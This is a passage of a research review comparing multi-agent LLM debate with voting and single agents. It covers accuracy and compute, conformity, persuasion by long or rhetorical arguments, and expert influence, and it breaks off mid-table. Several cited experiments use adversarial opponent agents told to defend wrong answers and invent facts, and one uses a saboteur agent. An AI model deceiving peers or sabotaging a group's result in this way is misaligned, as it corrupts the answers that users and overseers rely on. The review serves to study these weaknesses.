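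Other researchers have looked for conditions under which the expected belief in the correct answer rises. One is the private critique that Liu and colleagues add to the model. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes that this belief also grows on average if agents state how confident they are, the confident ones are more often right, and answers are weighted by confidence. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote. The proof treats agents as inferring a hidden concept from one another's answers and assumes, among other things, an "initial correct seed".

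Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, treat the martingale as a boundary case that some models fit and others don't. In their tests, Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing over a vote by debating, while the newer Qwen3-4B kept a gain through several rounds. They divide the net gain into three parts:

gain over the vote = minority answers recovered + new answers found − correct votes lost

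Suppose agents answer 100 questions and their first vote is right on 70. On another 15, at least one agent has the right answer but the vote misses it, and on the last 15 no agent has it. Debate then recovers 6 of the missed answers, finds 1 that no agent had, and turns 7 correct votes into wrong ones. The net gain is zero, even though the debate changed whether the answer was right on 14 questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) describes this kind of cancellation in real debates, which on average only slightly beat voting.

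### Debate against a vote

Researchers raised doubts about debate's advantage soon after the first experiments. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), originally titled *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, summarizes two studies from 2024. Smit and colleagues, who tested mainly medical questions, found that debate did not reliably beat other ways of combining answers. Qineng Wang and colleagues found that one agent with a sufficiently detailed prompt could do as well as a discussion between agents, but they used only three datasets.

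Choi and colleagues then used seven tests, including arithmetic, exam questions and common-sense reasoning, to compare debate with a vote. The table shows average accuracy for five agents that all read one another's responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
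| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The two-round debate did worse than the vote even though it used fifteen responses per question and the vote used five. With Qwen, most of the gap came from arithmetic, where two rounds of debate scored 76%, 23 points below the vote. The two methods averaged almost the same on the other six tests. With Llama, the vote stayed about 2.5 points ahead even when arithmetic was excluded. Three copies of GPT-4, a more capable model, scored within about a point of the vote on each of four tests after one round of debate.

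Choi and colleagues also found that earlier work may have favored debate because the software that extracts the final answer from each response sometimes picks the wrong number. On grade-school math, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% when they used Du and colleagues' extraction method. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. Some of debate's apparent improvement in reasoning may therefore have come from answers that were easier for software to read.

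Zhang and colleagues tested more kinds of debate, running five published methods on nine sets of questions about general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They used four models, which made 36 combinations for each method, and adjusted the methods to use about six model calls per question. None of the five significantly beat a single chain of thought in more than 20% of the combinations. Self-consistency did better still in most cases where a vote was possible, which excluded the programming tasks.

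With GPT-4o mini, debate methods did sometimes beat simpler ones. On the MATH benchmark, Du and colleagues' method scored 75.4%, compared with 74.0% for a vote and 72.9% for a single chain of thought. On one set of programming tasks, AgentVerse, which assigns roles and checks the result, scored 85.6%, compared with 78.1% for a chain of thought. But on MMLU, Du and colleagues' method scored 74.7%, below the 80.7% for a chain of thought. In 34 of 45 cases, the debate methods beat a model that was not told to reason step by step.

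### Ten agents that revise alone

A vote on the first answers uses much less computation than a debate, so it doesn't show what agents could do with the rest of that computation. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran ten copies of a small model for three rounds. In the debate, each agent read the other nine agents' responses. In a reflection control, each agent revised its own answer alone. In another control, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer prompt was enough to change the result. Every version ended in a vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school math problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult exam subjects.

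| Questions and model | Debate | Reflection control | Unrelated reasoning | Tokens, debate | Tokens, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
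| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate scored below the reflection control in all six comparisons while using more than twice the computation. It trailed the better control by a statistically significant margin for Qwen and Ministral, but not for Llama. On GSM-Hard, a single Qwen agent with one attempt scored 25.6%. Debate improved on that score by 33 points, but ten agents each revising alone improved on it by 35.

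Oddly, Qwen did best on GSM-Hard after reading about unrelated problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that those texts may have contained useful arithmetic steps. Their design may also have held debate back. Agents saw at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, and on GSM-Hard they could write at most 350 tokens themselves, so some arguments probably reached the others incomplete. All the models were small, and the result may not apply to models that are better at judging arguments.

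### One agent with the whole budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared teams of agents with a single agent that could think for longer. They limited thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working toward an answer, excluding the question and the answer itself. The single agent had the whole budget, while two debating agents shared it as they answered and then criticized each other. Another model call produced the debate's final answer. The questions required combining several facts, such as identifying a person from an event and then finding that person's birthplace.

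Tran and Kiela expected the single agent to win because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. The theorem implies that messages agents derive from some information can't contain more about the right answer than the information itself. An ideal reader with the full information can always do at least as well as one with only the messages, because it could write the messages itself and use them in the same way.

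The argument assumes an ideal reader, but real models may overlook a fact in the middle of a long text. It also assumes that the messages add nothing from outside. If one agent is a different model, its message can contain a fact that the single agent lacks.

The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
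| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, neither method had room for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent was 3 points ahead, and at 10,000 the difference had almost disappeared. Both methods improved little after 2,000 tokens. This is some evidence that computation, not the number of agents, determined the results, although debate was the most consistently strong of the five team designs.

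With the most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the single agent on one set of questions, by 47.0% to 41.9% at a limit of 5,000 tokens. A single agent that first had to list ambiguities and possible interpretations scored 45.5%, so a better prompt closed most of the gap. Systems with the same token limit also didn't always use the same number of tokens. With a limit of 1,000, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent wrote only about 220 to 290 tokens of visible reasoning per question, while a team working in sequence wrote about twice as much. The single agent still did better, correctly answering 124 questions that the team got wrong, while the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong.

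Tran and Kiela found that a team could do better than a single agent when the input was corrupted. They tested a sequential team, in which each agent does one step and passes its result to the next. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30% of the text with blanks or random words, but the team was ahead when they replaced 70%. Dividing the work into steps may help to separate the remaining facts from the noise. However, the single agent kept its lead when they added irrelevant sentences, and it was slightly ahead when they deleted 70% of the text. These tests did not include debate, so they are better evidence for dividing up a task than for debating it.

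### A vote or specialized roles

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared repeated judging with a division of roles in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* They gave every method the same evidence for each of 300 factual claims. A single judge labeled each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough information, or subject to conflicting evidence. For a vote, the same nine-billion-parameter model judged each claim five times, with the evidence in a different order each time.

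In the alternative, called the Tribunal, one role quoted evidence about the claim and another looked for counterevidence. A third role, the auditor, judged what each quotation established, without seeing who had proposed it or why. Software then computed the verdict from the quotations that passed. The first two roles did not read each other's responses, so the Tribunal was a structured review rather than a debate with rebuttals.

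The single judge was right on 186 claims, the vote on 196 and the Tribunal on 164. The vote and the Tribunal used similar amounts of computation, averaging 18,678 and 17,244 tokens per claim, but the vote was almost 11 percentage points more accurate.

The Tribunal lost mainly because it often declined to decide. It reached a verdict on 166 claims, and 78% of those verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of the single judge's. It declined on 132 claims, including 63 that the judge had right. It was also almost unable to return a verdict of conflicting evidence, which was the right label for 45 of the claims. When Pavlíček and colleagues used the Tribunal's verdict where there was one and the judge's otherwise, the combination was right on 195 claims, one fewer than the vote, so adding the Tribunal helped about as much as asking the same question four more times.

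### Budgets at which exchange does better

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable result in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model than those in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, on 1,000 difficult exam questions, and varied the number of agents and rounds to find the best use of each compute budget. They tested both debate and mixture-of-agents, in which several models answer, another layer of models combines those answers into new ones, and a final model writes the result. Its agents don't defend positions, and each layer receives only the previous layer's answers.

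One chain of thought scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times as much computation, the best vote scored 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%. Adding votes stopped helping at about ten samples, whereas mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest system tested. This may be partly because a model that reads several attempts can combine correct parts of each, as ChatGPT did in the problem about Carla's download.

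Debate's lead over voting was 1.3 points, and each score had a margin of error of about 3 points, so the lead could be chance. Mixture-of-agents led by 2.7 points, which is more convincing because similar configurations also did well. The best debate configuration had four agents and only two rounds. More rounds reduced accuracy with two agents and did not noticeably help with more than two. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting for budgets of up to three chains of thought.

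Zhao and colleagues also gave voting and debate the same amount of computation. With Qwen3-4B, a debate among four agents averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 samples. Most of this lead came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points. But when Zhao and colleagues applied the same final step directly to the agents' initial answers, the results were worse than with the full debate, so the exchange itself seems to have helped, at least for this model.

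### Mixing different models

Zhang and colleagues propose mixing models to remedy the weak results they found. Each time an agent responds, a randomly chosen model generates the response. This improved all the debate methods they considered. Models with different training may have learned different facts and may make different mistakes, so a mixed group is more likely to include one that gives the right answer.

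The same diversity also improves a vote, so a gain from mixing models is not necessarily a gain from debate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* shows in theory that starting with more diverse answers raises the chance of success but doesn't stop the later rounds from being a martingale. A mixed debate has to beat a vote among the same models to show that argument adds something. This test is difficult with only two agents, such as the pair Vamosi and Forkert used for questions on cause and effect, because their vote is a tie whenever they disagree.

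Agents built on different models or given different roles can still make the same mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a comparison of 71 models in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. In their own experiment, using an auditor from another model family did not make the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable. Choi and colleagues gave copies of one model different professions and found that whether debate beat voting depended on the subject. On medical questions, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%, but on grade-school math, debate scored 80.3% and voting scored 93.7%.

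Mixing strong and weak models can be worse than using only the strong ones. In Wunderlich and colleagues' tests, a mixture-of-agents system with three large models and two small ones in each proposing layer scored 67.5%, while a smaller system with only three large ones scored 70.1%. The small model was much weaker on its own, and it seems to have added more errors than useful ideas.

Zhao and colleagues made many slightly different versions of one model by adding random noise to its weights, then chose agents by what each would add to the group. Suppose two versions solve the same 70 of 100 practice problems, while a third solves only 50, including 20 that the others miss. The two most accurate versions together cover 70 problems, but either of them paired with the third covers 90. Groups chosen this way had more correct answers available and were more accurate after debating than ordinary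 groups.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure computation. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, Qwen's debates on GSM-Hard used 3.4 times as many tokens as the reflection control, but nearly all the extra tokens were text that the agents read, and they wrote only 4% more. Tran and Kiela limit only the thinking that agents write, so they don't count reading. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate running time, which also gives reading relatively little weight, because a model can process its input tokens together but has to write its output one token at a time. A debate can therefore use too much computation by one measure and a reasonable amount by another. Changing the measure doesn't justify the debates that Bertalanič and Fortuna ran, because they used more computation than the control and were no more accurate.

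The better method also depends on the number of attempts. With five, a vote usually works better than a short debate, because each new vote still adds information. After ten or more, another vote changes little, and letting a model read the existing answers can help more. This may explain why Wunderlich and colleagues found that exchanging answers had an advantage when models made many attempts, while Zhang and colleagues, with about six calls per question, mostly did not.

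Agents must also be able to recognize a better answer for an exchange to help. Most of the clear losses for debate come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, but size does not fully explain them, since Qwen3-4B did better than some larger, older models. Wunderlich and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which may need an exchange less. Tran and Kiela included them and found little or no advantage for debate on most questions.

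The gain from extra computation also depends on how hard the questions are. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted their questions by how often a single chain of thought succeeded, then measured the average effect of 15 to 20 times as much computation across all their methods. Accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions and from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard ones. On the easy questions, a debate can correct few errors but could change many right answers to wrong ones.

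## The case that debate lets one agent override the others

In a vote, every agent counts equally. Once agents can read one another's answers, some may count for more, because an agent that persuades two peers has in effect cast three votes. This helps when the persuasive agent is right. But an agent may also persuade its peers for reasons that have little to do with being right, such as the length of its argument or the size of its model.

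### What counts as dominance

An agent dominates a debate when it has more influence on the outcome than its accuracy warrants. To measure that influence, a researcher could change the agent's answer, keep everything else the same, and count how often the group's final answer changes. The warranted amount of influence also depends on how accurate the other agents are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

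Suppose several agents answer yes-or-no questions independently. One of them, the expert, is right 90% of the time, and the others are right 70% of the time. When two of the others disagree with the expert, either the expert is right and both others are wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081, or the expert is wrong and both others are right, with probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The expert is right in 62% of these disagreements, so the group should follow it against the majority. When three others disagree with it, the two probabilities are 0.0243 and 0.0343, and the expert is right only 41% of the time. Debate therefore hasn't failed when the expert prevails over two such peers, but the expert is dominating if it regularly prevails over three.

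An agent can speak the most, change the most minds or do most of the work without dominating a debate. In the example about the price that rises and falls by 20%, agent A could write three paragraphs about percentages and convince nobody. If C's multiplication persuades A and B, C has changed the most minds but hasn't dominated, because its answer was right and its calculation gave the others a reason to accept it. B might do most of the work by testing the calculation on several prices, even if it changes nobody's answer. The division of work can also shift during training, when a critic may take over the task from the agent it is meant to check.

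In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues separately measure engagement, balance, unequal influence and each agent's usefulness. They study subjects such as policy and city planning, where there is often no known right answer and so no way to compare an agent's influence with its accuracy. They also warn against treating agreement as a sign of success. If the agents agree because one of them dominated, adjusting the system to produce more agreement makes the problem worse.

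### How a wrong answer spreads

A group can override a correct agent even when no single agent dominates. In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu (2024) show mathematically that debate can settle on the majority opinion when the agents have similar capabilities or give similar responses. If that opinion is a misconception the models learned from shared training data, the debate is likely to settle on it. The result depends on these similarities, so it doesn't imply that agents with different knowledge will do the same.

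Shared training is a problem because agents may count one mistake several times. Suppose an agent doubles its odds on an answer for each peer that supports it. Three peers who reached the answer independently would multiply the odds by eight. If all three learned the same misconception from the same texts, they provide about as much evidence as one peer, and the odds should only double. An agent that sees three matching answers can't easily tell which situation it is in.

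Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied debate among models of unequal ability. From strongest to weakest, the models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Groups of three agents debated for two rounds on common-sense questions, MMLU exam questions and grade-school math. Each test used 100 questions and five runs. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote before and after the debate.

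| Agents | Common sense | MMLU | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

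The group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost 7 to 8 points on all three tests, although Llama, the stronger model, had the majority. After debating, the group scored below a single Llama agent on each test, by 12 points on MMLU. But three Llama agents without a weaker peer also lost 3 to 4 points, so Mistral accounts for only about half the drop. Groups of two GPT-4o mini agents and one weaker agent lost at most 2.2 points, which could be chance. The group with one agent of each kind improved on two of the three tests.

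In most groups, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. These counts can mislead, because a group that is right on 80 of 100 questions has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. The fall in the group's accuracy is stronger evidence.

The transcripts show how a stronger agent can abandon a correct answer. In one debate, the agents were asked how much more likely a die is to land above 3 than to land on even numbers twice in a row. GPT-4o mini correctly subtracted 25% from 50% and answered 25. After reading the other responses, it recalculated the second roll as if one of the even numbers were no longer on the die, and changed its answer to 33.33. In another debate, GPT-4o mini correctly answered that a concert hall can also serve as a theater, then switched to "university building", citing another agent's point about how versatile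 concert halls are.

Wynn and colleagues did not run a reflection control, so some of these changes might have happened without debate. They also didn't report whose answer each agent adopted. Their results are good evidence that debate can lower accuracy, but weaker evidence that one agent caused the drop.

### How many peers disagree

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied what gives a peer influence by controlling what five peers write to one deciding agent. Each peer normally gives an answer and a one-sentence reason. Some peers try to answer correctly, while the opponents have instructions to defend a particular wrong answer, inventing facts if necessary. The deciding agent reads all five responses in random order and chooses an answer.

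Many of the questions came from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. In the ambiguous version of a BBQ question, the text doesn't identify the person being asked about, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The clear version includes the information needed to choose a person. The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy on questions about race and ethnicity. Qwen2.5-14B's peers were built on the same model, while the reasoning model o4-mini faced opponents built on GPT-4o.

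| Opponents among the five peers | Qwen2.5-14B, ambiguous | Qwen2.5-14B, clear | o4-mini, ambiguous | o4-mini, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.3% | 94.2% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 96.3% | 91.4% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 96.1% | 73.4% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 48.4% | 66.8% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 71.8% | 32.6% | 54.7% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 21.3% | 24.2% | 27.8% | 71.7% |

A single opponent with a short argument had little effect. For most models, accuracy fell steeply only after the opponents became a majority, which suggests conformity more than dominance by one agent. Qwen2.5-14B was an exception on the clear questions, where two opponents lowered its accuracy by 21 points even though the other three peers were trying to answer correctly. o4-mini's accuracy fell much less when the text contained the answer, but five opponents still lowered it by 28 points.

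The experiment may exaggerate how readily agents give in. The prompt's instructions are to choose an answer based on the other agents' responses, so a deciding agent that follows the majority is partly following instructions. The opponents also all defend the same wrong answer. Agents that make honest mistakes may choose different wrong answers, and the deciding agent would then face a less united group.

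### More capable peers

Ko and colleagues also varied the model behind the opponents. When Qwen2.5-7B was the deciding agent, its accuracy on BBQ was 75.0% against three opponents built on the same model, 69.7% against three built on Qwen2.5-14B, and 67.0% against three built on GPT-4o. With only one opponent, accuracy still fell from 88.9% against Qwen2.5-7B to 84.4% against GPT-4o.

The prompt didn't identify the models, so the deciding agent could judge its peers only by their text. The more capable opponents typically wrote fewer than ten extra words, so length is unlikely to explain their influence. Capability wasn't the only factor. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 22.6% with three Qwen2.5-14B opponents and 25.2% with three GPT-4o opponents. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments from an agent's own model family may be more persuasive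 to it.

These opponents were designed to be wrong, but in an ordinary debate the more capable agent is usually the more accurate one, so it should have some extra influence. An early study, *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2023), found that models could settle their disagreements on common-sense questions through debate, but that a stronger model could dominate a weaker one. This is useful on questions the stronger model gets right, but it becomes a problem if the weaker model gives way just as easily on questions the stronger one gets wrong.

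Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, used a task with no correct answer. Their agents play a naming game with meaningless labels such as "fmhja". Each population has 24 agents, with eight copies each of a large, a medium and a small model from one family. Each agent starts with 20 copies of its own model's label in memory. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker gives one label to a randomly chosen listener, and the label replaces the oldest one in the listener's memory. The game usually ends with the whole population using one label.

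In all seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often. With the Gemma 4 family it won 78% of games, compared with the one third expected by chance. Minegishi and colleagues also tried populations with only two models from a family, where chance is 50%, and the stronger model won 67% to 83% of games. When they mixed three models of similar size from different families, the models won 39%, 36% and 25% of games, so none had a clear advantage.

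They explain the result by how strongly a model favors the label that is most common in its memory. If label *k* makes up a share *m* of the memory, the agent gives that label with

probability = *m* × [1 + *w*(*m* − *M*)]

*M* is the sum of the squared shares of all the labels, and *w* is what Minegishi and colleagues call the model's assertion strength. If *w* is zero, the agent gives each label as often as it appears in its memory. Suppose one label fills 60% of the memory and another fills 40%, so that *M* is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The smallest Gemma model, with a *w* of 2.52, would give the majority label 72% of the time, and the largest, with a *w* of 3.44, would give it 77% of the time.

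The large model therefore keeps repeating its own label for longer, while the smaller models switch between labels and repeat those they have received. The large model still responds to its peers, and if another label becomes the most common in its memory, it will favor that one just as strongly. Minegishi and colleagues estimated *w* from the same games whose results it explains, so its agreement with those results is not an independent prediction. The method also failed to distinguish the large and medium models in the families available only through a company's servers.

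No label in the game is more accurate than another, so accuracy can't justify one model's greater influence. The game meets the definition of dominance, but no agent gives up a right answer. The agents also exchange no reasons, so a small model can't persuade a larger one with a good argument. The result is most relevant to debates where reasons matter little, such as when agents have to settle on a file format or can't check one another's claims.

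### Longer arguments

People who talk the most in a conversation often have more influence than their knowledge justifies. Ko and colleagues tested whether the same is true of language models by giving one opponent more space to defend its wrong answer. All the agents in each test used the same Qwen2.5 model.

| BBQ questions and model | One sentence | Three sentences | Five sentences | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
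|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, ambiguous, 7B | 97.9% | 97.7% | 96.7% | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Gender, clear, 7B | 77.2% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| Race, ambiguous, 7B | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.2% | 92.2% | 90.4% |
| Race, clear, 7B | 85.8% | 86.4% | 85.3% | 83.9% | 82.7% |
| Gender, ambiguous, 14B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Gender, clear, 14B | 81.4% | 79.8% | 77.5% | 77.2% | 71.9% |
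| Race, ambiguous, 14B | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Race, clear, 14B | 91.4% | 89.1% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 81.2% |

As the length increased from one sentence to three paragraphs, the 7B model lost 3 to 4 points on every kind of BBQ question. The 14B model lost almost nothing on the ambiguous questions but 9 to 10 points on the clear ones. BBQ has thousands of these questions, so the larger drops are unlikely to be due to chance. On the exam questions and the tasks about choosing software tools, neither model lost as much as 3 points, and some of those differences amount to only a few questions.

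Ko and colleagues suggest that a single long argument can do as much harm as adding a second opponent. This is roughly true of the 7B model on the clear questions. But the 14B model lost 16 to 18 points when a second opponent joined with a one-sentence argument, considerably more than it lost when one opponent wrote three paragraphs.

The drops do not prove that length itself persuades, because three paragraphs have room for more reasons than one sentence, and even reasons for a wrong answer may have some merit. In one example, a man has just started counseling at a crisis center, and a woman there is "an experienced therapist who was able to help". The question is who provides counseling, and the expected answer is the woman. An opponent argued in five sentences that there was not enough information, and the deciding agent accepted this because the text never explicitly states that she counseled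 him. That objection is too strict, but a reader could find it persuasive at any length. A fairer test would lengthen the argument with repetition, without changing the reasons.

The setting also limits what the result implies about debate. Both models are small, and the deciding agent reads each argument only once and is told not to explain its choice. It can't question the opponent, and the other peers can't reply to the long argument. In a real debate they could, although the long argument might also persuade them. The small models that Srivastava and colleagues tested did debate, and they too tended to prefer the longer of two conflicting explanations.

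### Style and claims of expertise

Ko and colleagues then told three opponents to argue in a particular style, by claiming experience and authority, using formal logic and evidence, or appealing to emotion. The 7B model was no more likely to give in to these opponents than to ordinary ones, and on some BBQ questions it did slightly better against them. Authority and logic lowered the 14B model's accuracy on the exam questions. All three styles lowered its accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions, by as much as 7 points, but none affected its accuracy on the clear ones.

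The comparison probably understates the effect of rhetoric. The ordinary opponents already had instructions to be persuasive, and some of those instructions explicitly allowed them to cite fake authorities. Adding claims of expertise therefore changed their arguments less than it would have changed plain explanations. Such claims also give an agent less reason to defer than a stated track record would, because a track record shows how often a peer has been right.

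Long arguments hurt the 14B model on clear questions, while rhetoric hurt it on ambiguous ones. A single weakness for persuasive text doesn't explain both results, and the model's greater capability did not give it general protection.

### When correct agents have more influence

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) found that being right can itself make an agent more influential. They simulated groups of 32 agents built on one of four small models. The agents exchanged short messages for eight rounds. On the math questions, each agent chose between two answers and gave one reason for its choice. The software presented some of an agent's neighbors as friendly and others as unfriendly.

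In all four models, more groups moved from a wrong majority to a right one than the reverse. To find out why, El and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each neighbor's answer pulls an agent toward one side, with separate weights for right and wrong answers. The table shows the total weight of a friendly neighbor.

| Model | Neighbor with the right answer | Neighbor with the wrong answer |
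|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.22 | 2.91 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.04 | 1.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.12 | 1.81 |

A correct neighbor pulled agents toward its answer 11% to 17% more strongly than a wrong one. Unfriendly neighbors pushed agents away from the neighbors' answers more strongly when those answers were wrong, which also helped the group. The martingale theorem of Choi and colleagues leaves out this kind of advantage for correct answers. Even a small advantage can make a large difference over several rounds, because each agent that switches to the right answer then influences its own neighbors.

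Even so, the weights show that neighbors' influence was only loosely related to their accuracy. In every model, two friendly neighbors with the wrong answer outweighed one with the right answer. If the two have made the same mistake, the agent gives them too much weight.

El and colleagues estimated these weights from the simulations as they ran and didn't change the neighbors' answers to test their effect. On an easy question, many neighbors are right, and the agent is also likely to reach the right answer without them. This can make correct neighbors look more influential than they are. The statistical model includes each agent's own leaning on a question, but that may not remove this effect completely. The model also leaves out the content of the messages, so it can't show whether better reasons gave the correct agents their advantage.

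These results may differ from Wynn and colleagues' partly because the questions covered a different subject. An agent can check a step in a calculation more easily than it can prove that "theater" is a better answer than "university building". In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, almost every group lost accuracy on common-sense questions, while several improved on grade-school math. But a group of three Llama agents lost accuracy on math too, so agents may not check reasons even when they can.

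### When an expert has too little influence

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that groups with a clear expert did worse than the expert. They should have done about as well if agents readily submitted to one dominant peer. In the main experiments, four agents discussed a task for four rounds and then voted. One task was to rank 15 items by how useful they would be to a crew that has crash-landed on the moon. One agent received the information behind NASA's expert ranking, and in some runs the others learned which agent was the expert.

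The researchers measured error by adding up how far each item was from its correct position. When teams knew who the expert was, their errors were 82% larger than the expert's own. When they didn't know, their errors were 79% larger, so failing to recognize the expert was not the main problem. In a similar task about survival at sea, errors were 59% larger than the expert's when teams knew who the expert was and 56% larger when they didn't.

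In the transcripts, the agents seem to have treated the expert's ranking as one opinion among several. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater was not very useful because the crew would be on the light side of the moon and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent agreed that these points were valid, then proposed ranking the heater eighth as a compromise. On the moon task, teams whose members proposed more compromises did worse relative to the expert (a correlation of 0.55), and teams whose members deferred to the expert did better. Teams also did worse when the expert was more willing to concede. These are correlations, so difficult discussions may have led to both more compromises and larger errors. In the sea task, the same patterns were too weak to be statistically significant.

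On all three ranking tasks, teams fell further behind the expert as they grew from two to eight agents and more agents without the expert's knowledge influenced the result. These experiments used two relatively weak models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams that included stronger models, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Here the expert was whichever agent did best on each question. The table's last column shows how often at least one agent was right, which is the score a team would get if it always picked the member with the best answer.

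| Benchmark | Best single model | Team not told who the expert is | Team told | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (math problems) | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

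Teams that weren't told who the expert was scored within 2 points of the best single model on four benchmarks, but 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. Their scores were between 6.3% and 41.1% lower, in relative terms, than those in the last column. The last column is a very demanding standard, because an agent may be right by luck and have no argument that would convince anyone. Teams that were told who the expert was beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, so they did use the information. Teams wouldn't have this information in practice, because identifying the best agent for each question required checking the answers.

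To test whether one agent could take over, Pappu and colleagues also gave one team member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result. The team's ranking hardly got worse in either survival task. The researchers suggest that the agents' habit of compromising weakens a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's. Rankings make compromise easy, because a team can move an item halfway between two proposed positions. A multiple-choice question has no answer halfway between A and B, so the agents must accept or reject a bad argument.

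## What makes an agent change its answer

An agent may change its answer during a debate because a peer's reasons convinced it (persuasion), because other agents held the new answer (conformity), or because models often answer differently on a second attempt (spontaneous change). These look alike in a transcript, since the agent usually justifies its new answer in all three cases. To separate them, researchers have to control what the agent reads before it answers again.

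### Sorting the changes by cause

Hao and colleagues gave exam questions from MMLU-Pro to five GPT-4o agents and studied the 1,040 on which the agents' first answers differed. Each agent then answered again in three separate runs, starting from the same first answer each time. One run was the reflection control, another added the peers' answers, and the third added the peers' reasoning as well. The table sorts the 5,200 cases, one per agent per question, by the least information that changed the agent's answer. The rows for peers count only changes to an answer that a peer had given.

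| What changed the answer | Cases | Share | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
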